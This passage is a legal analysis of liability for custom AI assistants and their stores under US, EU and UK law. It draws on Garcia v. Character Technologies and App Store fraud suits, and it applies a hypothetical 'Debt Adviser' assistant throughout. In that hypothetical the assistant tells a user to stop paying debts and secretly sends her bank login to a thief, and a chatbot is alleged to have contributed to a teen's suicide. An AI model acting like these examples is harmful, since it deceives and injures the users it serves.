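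An assistant store resembles Amazon in *Bolger* but is more involved in one respect, because a company such as OpenAI runs the model that produces every answer, while Amazon only handled a finished battery. Under the Texas approach, the store would probably not be liable, because it never owns the assistant or sells it to the user.

Even in California, the woman would have trouble with this claim. Courts generally don't treat ideas and information as products, so a book of bad financial advice isn't a defective product the way an exploding battery is. The economic loss rule is probably an even bigger obstacle, because strict liability normally covers injuries and damaged property, not money lost through bad advice. A medical AI assistant that recommended a wrong dose and put someone in hospital would make a much better test case.

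### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important American ruling on a custom assistant came from such a case of physical harm. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023 and grew more withdrawn. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, especially one imitating Daenerys Targaryen, and wrote in a journal that he had fallen in love with her. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last conversation with that character. A user of the service had created the character, according to Tubefilter (2024).

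His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders and Google. She didn't sue the character's creator. Her claims included defective design, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

The companies asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 it let most of the claims proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, 2025). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the app caused Sewell's death. The court accepted for now the allegation that user-made characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, which helps explain how the case could proceed without the character's creator. If courts accept the same allegation about other assistants, it would weaken the argument that whoever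 wrote the instructions is responsible for a bad answer.

A researcher who worked on the case told Fortune that Character Technologies didn't use Section 230 as a defence. The company relied mainly on the First Amendment, arguing that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes that this argument let the company avoid saying whether it was the publisher. If an AI company calls its model's output the company's own speech, it undermines any later claim under Section 230 that the output is somebody else's content.

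Judge Anne Conway wasn't prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. She said the companies hadn't explained why words assembled by a language model qualify. Goldman, a law professor, calls this clearly wrong because speech consists of words strung together. Goldman thinks the real question is who the speaker is.

Conway also ruled that the app counted as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The alleged design faults included failing to check users' ages, giving the characters human mannerisms and offering no way to exclude indecent content or report problems. A Florida court had made a similar distinction in a case about the Lyft taxi app, which had allegedly distracted a driver. Goldman thinks the distinction makes no sense, because nobody can describe the app's faults without discussing what the characters say. Chambers'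 *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, presents the ruling as evidence that courts are extending to chatbots an approach they first used for social media.

Under this distinction, product liability probably wouldn't cover the $20,000 the Debt Adviser user lost, because the advice to stop paying is an idea. The platform's failure to warn her before it sent her bank login to an outside server is closer to a design fault, but she would still have to get around the economic loss rule to recover the $8,000.

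### Google's role and the model company

Google did not run Character.AI or create the character. The company's founders had worked on language models at Google before leaving to start it, and Google later supplied it with specialised computing. In 2024 Google rehired the founders and paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the company's model.

Conway let two theories against Google proceed. One treated Google as the maker of a defective component. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model was first built at Google and that Google took a substantial part in integrating its technology into the app. Conway noted that it wouldn't have been enough to allege that the app used technology similar to what Google had made public.

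The other theory was that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a dangerous product. This requires both actual knowledge and substantial help. As evidence of knowledge, Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of such models. On substantial help, Conway distinguished the case from the Supreme Court's decision that Twitter wasn't liable for terrorists' use of its service. Twitter had offered the terrorists only what it offered everybody, while Google had allegedly adapted its computing services to Character Technologies' needs.

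In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson said that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. Goldman worries that the component theory could make every company that supplies a model strictly liable for whatever other firms build with it. Model companies might then stop letting outsiders customise their models, which would end most custom assistants.

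That fear seems somewhat exaggerated, because the ruling depended on allegations of unusually close involvement. A company that sells the same model to thousands of customers resembles Twitter more than Google did. But the component theory also covers a defective part, no matter who assembles the product. If the plain model often tells people in debt to stop paying, the woman could argue that the model is the defective part. The economic loss rule would then be the model company's best defence.

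### A settlement and a bankruptcy

On 7 January 2026, before the case reached trial, the parties agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies had also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not include the settlement terms.

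Because the companies settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges don't have to follow it. The settlement also doesn't show that the companies would have lost, since companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid a public trial about a child's death.

A plaintiff with a strong claim will still recover little from a company that can't pay. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. In early December, the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets are usually paid first, and most people with lawsuits share what is left. If Debt Adviser's store went bankrupt with enough money to pay 10% of such claims, the woman would receive $2,800 on a judgment for her $28,000. Plaintiffs therefore have a strong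 reason to sue a large model company as well as the store, as Garcia did by suing Google along with Character.AI.

### Promises that a store is safe

Since *Diep*, people who lost money to fake apps have focused their lawsuits on Apple's advertising. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Crypto Scam, App Store Trust Deception Suit* (2025) describes a June 2025 suit of this kind. In July 2026, three people sued Apple over a fake version of Sparrow Wallet, a Bitcoin wallet with no iPhone app. They lost about $1.8 million in total, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Over Fake Bitcoin Wallet Scam in App Store* (2026).

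Their complaint, *Ramirez et al v Apple Inc* (2026), argues that Apple led customers to trust the app by advertising a rigorous review process. It quotes Apple's description of the App Store as "a safe and trusted place to discover and download apps". The plaintiffs also allege that Apple often did little when victims reported fraud. Sparrow's developer had complained publicly about a fake in January 2024, more than a year before these thefts. Apple responded that it had quickly removed the fakes and closed the accounts behind them.

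Such claims are hard to win because the plaintiff has to connect the loss to a particular statement. In *Kapil v. Apple*, three people lost money to fake cryptocurrency apps, one of them more than $1.2 million. In July 2025 a judge dismissed their complaint but allowed them to rewrite it (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kapil v. Apple, Inc* (2025)). They had quoted Apple's marketing without specifying which statements each had read, when, or how the statements had influenced their decisions.

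The judge also found that the plaintiffs couldn't recover the stolen money from Apple as restitution, because it had gone to the thieves. Restitution makes a company return what it gained from the plaintiff, and Apple had gained nothing from these free downloads. Some consumer laws also let victims seek damages, which aren't limited to what the company gained.

The woman in the Debt Adviser case has a stronger claim than the *Kapil* plaintiffs if she read "reviewed for safety" on the store's page just before opening the assistant and would not have used it otherwise. She would also have to show that the statement was misleading. If a person had tested Debt Adviser for an hour and missed the problem, the store could reply that its statement was true. But she could argue that a reasonable customer would expect more than a software scan of two sentences of instructions, if nobody had tried the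 assistant. This claim also avoids the dispute over who wrote the advice, because the store wrote its own home page.

The user might have a similar claim about the assistant's presentation if it called itself a licensed debt counsellor. In Garcia's case, some characters presented themselves as licensed therapists, but Garcia hadn't alleged that her son believed they held licences. Her deception claim survived because she had alleged that he thought the characters were real people. A user therefore has to show which false impression affected her.

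### Whether careful vetting increases the risk

Store operators might worry that if they inspect assistants, courts will hold them responsible for what they miss. In general, someone who volunteers to do a job has to do it with reasonable care. For example, a passer-by who directs traffic around an accident, though not required to, may be liable for waving a car into a lorry.

Section 230 removes most of this risk for other people's content. Congress passed it partly to encourage companies to monitor what they host. Under the casino ruling, even a careless attempt to remove harmful material is protected, because removing it is an act of publishing. So, as far as that decision goes, a store that tests Debt Adviser with 100 questions and misses the problem is in no worse legal position than one that doesn't test it.

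If courts decide that a model's answers are the company's own content, vetting can increase the company's legal risk, because its test results could become evidence of what it knew, as Google's internal research did in Garcia's case. A store that found Debt Adviser giving ruinous advice in 30 of 100 tests, and listed it anyway, would look very bad in court. But avoiding tests wouldn't protect the store from liability. Conway accepted that releasing a product with foreseeable dangers can create a duty to take precautions, and a company can hardly claim that bad financial advice from a chatbot was unforeseeable.

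A store can control its advertising more easily. Anthropic warns that its standard check is limited, so a disappointed user has little to sue over. Apple has faced several lawsuits over its broader promises. A store can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less as well as by checking more, which is an awkward incentive. Still, an accurate description helps users judge how much caution they need.

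### Contracts with users and creators

Stores also use contracts to limit their liability. In *Diep*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that Apple's terms might protect it against claims for negligence, breach of contract and some wrongs by third parties. But the terms couldn't protect Apple from liability for its own false or misleading statements. A disclaimer that the store "makes no guarantee of safety" would therefore not protect it from liability for a misleading promise on its home page.

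A store's contracts with creators commonly include an indemnity, the creator's promise to repay the store if somebody sues it over the creator's product. An indemnity doesn't reduce what the user can claim from the store. If a court ordered the store to pay the woman $28,000, the store could demand that sum from Debt Adviser's creator, but a thief who has disappeared won't pay it. Indemnities work better against established companies, but those companies are less likely to steal bank logins.

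An indemnity could also ruin an honest amateur. A teacher whose free budgeting tutor gave one bad answer could in theory owe the store its legal costs, even if the model caused the error. A fairer contract would limit the indemnity to what the creator controls, such as the instructions and the server.

### New laws on chatbots and app stores

Most of the recent American laws in this area protect children or people who form attachments to chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and must remind children that they are talking to a machine. A person injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. The law would apply to a service like Character.AI but probably not to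 Debt Adviser.

Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, could help the woman more. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The model company developed the system and the creator arguably modified it, so neither could use that defence. They could still dispute what caused her losses or argue that somebody else was at fault.

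In 2025 Utah and Texas passed laws that require app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a child downloads an app. A federal judge blocked the Texas law that December, shortly before it was due to take effect. These laws regulate who may download an app and don't make the store responsible for an app that steals from adults.

In September 2025, U.S. senators introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers for defective design. That would settle one of the main disputes in Garcia's case. President Trump, by contrast, signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, so California's rules stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

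## Who is liable under European and British law

Suppose the woman who used Debt Adviser lives in Munich. Bad advice cost her €20,000, and a thief used her bank login to take another €8,000. In the United States, Section 230 would block most claims that the store should have rejected or removed the assistant. European law also protects stores from liability for other people's material, but a store can lose that protection once it knows about the problem.

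### What the store knew

The EU's Digital Services Act exempts a hosting service from liability for material it stores at a user's request, if the service doesn't know the material is illegal or acts quickly once it finds out. The Act kept this approach from the EU's earlier E-Commerce Directive. *Platform responsibility in the European Union* contrasts that directive with Section 230 and points out that the directive's exemptions didn't themselves make anyone liable. So even if a store loses the exemption, the woman still needs a legal basis for her claim.

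Suppose another user reports to the store on Monday, with a screenshot, that Debt Adviser asks for bank passwords. The store ignores the report, and the woman loses her money on Friday. An American court would probably treat leaving the assistant up as a protected publishing decision. In the EU, the report would probably end the exemption, because a careful employee could recognise the problem without detailed legal analysis. A complaint that Debt Adviser "gives bad advice" probably wouldn't end it, since bad advice isn't necessarily illegal.

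A store can also learn about a problem from its own tests. The Act imposes no general duty to monitor, and a store doesn't lose its exemption merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith. But if it finds Debt Adviser collecting bank logins, it has to act.

The exemption has limits even for a store that knew nothing. A court can still order the store to stop or prevent an infringement, according to the text of the Act in Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring*. On platforms where consumers make contracts with traders, the exemption also does not cover consumer protection claims if the platform's presentation would lead an average consumer to believe that the platform itself, or someone under its authority or control, provides the product.

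Debt Adviser might fit this exception because it answers inside the chatbot's window. Much would depend on how clearly the store named the creator. But if a hobbyist made the assistant, or the woman never made a contract with the creator, the exception probably wouldn't apply.

### Whether the operator is only a host

Storing a creator's instructions looks like ordinary hosting. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that custom GPTs are the clearest case of hosting in ChatGPT, because creators upload instructions and files and expect OpenAI to keep them. Any registered user can open a public GPT, so ChatGPT is also an "online platform", the Act's term for a host that makes its users' material available to the public. It doesn't matter how many people open a particular GPT. The same reasoning should cover the skills in a plugin, but not the program on an MCP server,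 because OpenAI never stores that program.

The main objection, which Lorente and Gardhouse take from Hacker and colleagues, is that the answers come from the model, not the user. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that a company can lose its status as a host if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting its users' content. A company whose model generates the content is even more involved than one that promotes it. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's answers are not hosted material, and base their argument on the stored prompts and instructions.

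OpenAI might therefore be exempt from liability for a creator's instruction to "tell every user to stop paying" but not for its model's answer. As in the United States, its position would be weaker if the creator's instructions hadn't called for the bad advice, and a store would be in a stronger position if another company supplied the model.

The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that ChatGPT was a "very large online search engine". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million for this status. They say it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. The designation also doesn't settle whether OpenAI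 is merely a host for its assistants.

From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the risk assessment could cover the chat function as a "related system". If so, it would probably cover plugins too, since they run inside the chat.

### Reasons, complaints and traders' names

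The Act also requires every hosting service to accept reports of illegal content and explain its moderation decisions. Each explanation must cover the facts, the rule that was broken and whether software made the decision. OpenAI's general policy is only that it "may notify" people of its reasons, but in the EU it must do so when it delists a creator's work. It is less clear whether this duty applies to a plugin that OpenAI rejects before publication.

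Online platforms must also accept complaints about their decisions for at least six months, free of charge, and must not rely entirely on software to resolve them. Platforms where consumers make contracts with traders must collect each trader's name, contact details, proof of identity and payment details, and make a reasonable effort to check them. Small companies are exempt from both sets of duties, so a community registry of skills might not have to verify anyone.

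These duties can help the woman get her money back, because the Act lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach. If the store ignored Monday's report, she could argue that a proper response would have removed Debt Adviser before Friday. If the store failed to identify a trader, she would have to show that checking the trader's identity would have prevented her loss, which is harder because thieves often use someone else's identity.

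### When an assistant is a product

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and, like that law, makes manufacturers strictly liable. The new directive expressly covers software, including software that runs in the cloud, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. It leaves much less doubt than American law about whether an app is a product.

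Some uncertainty remains because information is not a product under the directive. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old law, an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a painful skin reaction, but the Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. If a medical AI assistant gave the same advice, its provider could argue that the answer was only information.

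The injured user could reply that a newspaper prints words somebody chose, while an assistant produces its answer by running software. Under the directive, software can cause damage "through its execution", so the user seems to have the better argument. Courts haven't yet been able to decide this, because the directive covers only products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A creator who publishes a skill made only of text is closer to the newspaper's position.

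An assistant can have several manufacturers. OpenAI develops ChatGPT and its model, but the creator of Debt Adviser could also count as a manufacturer for developing the assistant or putting their name on it, provided they act commercially. A free product can still be commercial, and software supplied in exchange for personal data usually is. A teacher who shares a vocabulary tutor as a hobby is probably outside the directive. The directive also excludes free open-source software supplied non-commercially, which should rule out many skills in community registries.

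A manufacturer is also liable for a defective component that it authorised somebody else to add. Merely making it technically possible to connect the component isn't enough. The directive gives the example of a smart television presented as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company. If the app is defective, both companies are liable. A user could argue that OpenAI likewise authorises each plugin it reviews and lists. Courts may not accept this argument, but if they did, reviewing plugins would be legally riskier than letting users connect to any server they like.

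Connected services, such as the traffic data in a navigation system, can also be components. The loan-comparison service in Debt Adviser might qualify, because the assistant can't recommend loans without it.

### Liability for updates

Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence for software, updates and connected services that the manufacturer still controls. If a medical assistant started recommending twice the safe dose after OpenAI replaced its model, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by showing that the assistant was safe when it first appeared.

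A commercial creator might also be liable, since publishing in ChatGPT arguably means consenting to OpenAI's model updates. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, which can then try to recover a share from the other. The directive lets a larger manufacturer agree in advance not to seek repayment from a small software supplier. If the larger company agrees, this could protect a small firm from being ruined by somebody else's model.

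The 1985 law still applies to products on the market before 9 December. An older assistant can come under the new directive if an update changes it substantially, which means altering its performance or purpose in an unforeseen way and also creating or increasing a danger. A new model that only writes more politely wouldn't qualify, but one that lets an assistant make payments might.

### Proving the defect

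An injured user normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A defect in an assistant is hard to prove because the assistant's answers vary and the company may have retired the model. The directive therefore lets courts order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. This could include test results, records of model changes and earlier complaints, though courts must protect trade secrets.

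The court must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't disclose the evidence, or if the user shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the user only has to show that a defect was likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

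A company can't avoid liability by arguing that its model is unpredictable, because a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour is still liable for the harm it causes. Warnings don't make a defective product safe, and contracts can't limit what the injured person may claim. A label such as Anthropic's "Community" may help users decide how far to trust a connector, but it wouldn't protect the manufacturer from such a claim.

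A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard for a well-known problem such as prompt injection.

### When the store is only an intermediary

A store that is neither the manufacturer nor an importer is liable only if an average consumer would think that the product came from the store or somebody under its control, and the store fails to name a responsible business when the injured person asks. The store has one month to answer.

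The business that the store names must be established in the EU, so a store could verify a creator's identity and still have no suitable business to name. For example, if Debt Adviser's creator lives in Brazil and has no EU importer or representative, the store may have to pay. Large stores could avoid this by requiring commercial creators outside the EU to appoint a representative there, though the cost would drive some small creators away.

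### Which countries have changed their laws

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no public progress.

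Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's statement *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Someone injured by an app in Vienna may therefore have to rely on the old Austrian law for now. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite it.

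The national laws should be very similar, because the directive generally forbids countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules, but Reed Smith found some differences. Finland is keeping its rule that manufacturers are liable even for defects nobody could have discovered, and the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for injured people to use the presumptions.

### Why the debt adviser falls outside

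The new directive would probably still not help the woman in Munich. It compensates for death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. Her €20,000 in penalties and interest is a purely financial loss. The stolen €8,000 probably is too, because the thief didn't damage or destroy any of her property. Her bank login leaked, but nobody deleted or corrupted it.

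If the experience made her ill, she could claim for therapy and lost wages, because the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm. She probably still could not claim for the original €28,000. A case like Sewell Setzer's fits the directive much better because it involves a death, though his family would still have to prove that the app was defective and caused it.

Her bank will usually have to refund payments she didn't authorise, unless she was grossly negligent. Handing her login to a chatbot might count as gross negligence. She could also claim under data protection law for the misuse of her login, or under consumer law if the store's promise that assistants were "reviewed for safety" misled her.

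Claiming for the bad advice is harder. German law mostly excludes negligence claims for purely financial losses, while French law generally allows them. She might therefore have a better claim if she lived in Strasbourg, even though the EU has just harmonised its product liability rules.

### Roles under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system for work. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT and its models. A company whose staff use Debt Adviser would be a deployer, but someone who uses it for her own debts would not be.

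It is less clear whether the creator of a custom assistant is a provider. Debt Adviser has its own name and purpose, which suggests that its creator is one, but the creator may have written only a paragraph of text. The answer matters most for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing whether people qualify for credit. A creator who turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with duties such as managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight. Debt Adviser probably isn't high-risk, because it advises borrowers rather than assessing them for a lender.

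Writing instructions for a custom assistant doesn't make its creator a provider of the underlying model, because it involves no training. Under 2025 European Commission guidelines, anyone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Companies that make general-purpose models must document them, give information to businesses that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A creator could learn a model's known weaknesses from this information, but an amateur may not understand it.

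The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply the same day, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 without changing their content (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August as planned.

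The Act also bans AI systems that exploit people's economic difficulties to distort their behaviour in seriously harmful ways. An assistant built to steal from people in debt might break that ban. Authorities could then fine its creator, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation.

### The liability law the EU dropped

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help claimants who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The proposal covered whatever losses national law recognised, so it could have made a claim like the woman's easier to prove in countries such as France. But it wouldn't have created a right to compensation in countries that exclude such losses.

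The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right opposed them (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Its rules for preventing harm may be complete, but it doesn't provide compensation for people who are harmed anyway.

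### Britain's code for app stores

Most of these EU laws don't apply in the United Kingdom. Northern Ireland is a partial exception because it also has to implement the new product liability directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. In the rest of the country, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines products as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether it covers an assistant used only online. But Britain kept the EU's older exemption for hosts, which also ends when the host knows about illegal material.

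English courts usually refuse to compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness, but they make an exception if the defendant took responsibility for advice and the claimant reasonably relied on it. A British user of Debt Adviser could argue that the store took responsibility by promising a safety review. The store would reply that it promised only to check assistants and did not take responsibility for everything they say.

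The British government published a code of practice for app store operators and app developers in December 2022. Under the code, operators should publish their security and privacy requirements, check new apps and updates before approving them, and provide a way to report malicious apps. They should remove an app within 48 hours of verifying that it is clearly malicious, then review the developer's other apps. If an operator rejects an app, it should explain what has to change.

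Under the code, developers should request only the permissions their apps need, fix security flaws and give researchers a way to report them. Users should also know who can access their data, why, and in which countries. The code is voluntary, so an operator doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it, but some clauses repeat duties under data protection law.

The stores' published information is only weak evidence of whether they comply. Apple and Google publish their rules, describe their checks and accept reports and appeals, so they seem to meet the procedural clauses. The 48-hour limit is much harder to check, because it starts when the operator verifies that an app is malicious, and outsiders don't know when that happened. Apple typically took four days to act on an official notice in the EU, but most of those notices concerned intellectual property, so the figure doesn't show whether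 Apple meets the limit. An operator could also take months to verify that an app is malicious and still meet the limit.

Several clauses would suit an assistant store with few changes. The limit on permissions applies naturally to a plugin that requests access to email, and information about where data goes would be especially useful when a creator runs an MCP server. Explaining rejections and reviewing a malicious developer's other products would be as useful for assistants as for apps.

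The clauses on updates fit assistants less well. Under them, operators should contact developers whose apps have gone two years without an update, but the time since an assistant's last update reveals little, because the assistant can change whenever its model does. Stores also can't check updates to an MCP server's program. A creator can't fix a model's vulnerability to prompt injection, but can give the assistant fewer tools.

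The code deals with security and privacy, so it would cover Debt Adviser's theft of a bank login but not its advice to stop paying credit cards. For assistants, the code would need an extra clause on testing what they tell people and retesting whenever the model changes.

The table applies each set of rules to an assistant like Debt Adviser. One company may appear in several rows.

| Party | Digital Services Act | Product Liability Directive | AI Act | UK code (voluntary) |
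|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | No exemption for its own instructions; must identify itself if it is a trader on a marketplace | Probably a manufacturer if it acts commercially | Possibly a provider; extra duties if the use is high-risk | Limit permissions, fix security flaws, explain data use |
| Operator of a connected tool | No exemption for information it supplies itself | May be liable for a defective component | Few duties unless it supplies AI itself | Same as the creator if it is also the developer; otherwise not directly covered |
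| Store operator | Exempt for stored material until it knows of illegality; must handle reports and give reasons | Liable if it is also the manufacturer, or if it seems to be the supplier and can't name a responsible EU business | Few duties unless it is also a provider | Check submissions, remove malicious items within 48 hours, explain rejections |
| Model company | Probably no exemption for answers its model writes | Manufacturer of the model, including updates it controls | Must document the model; more duties for the most powerful models | Not directly covered |
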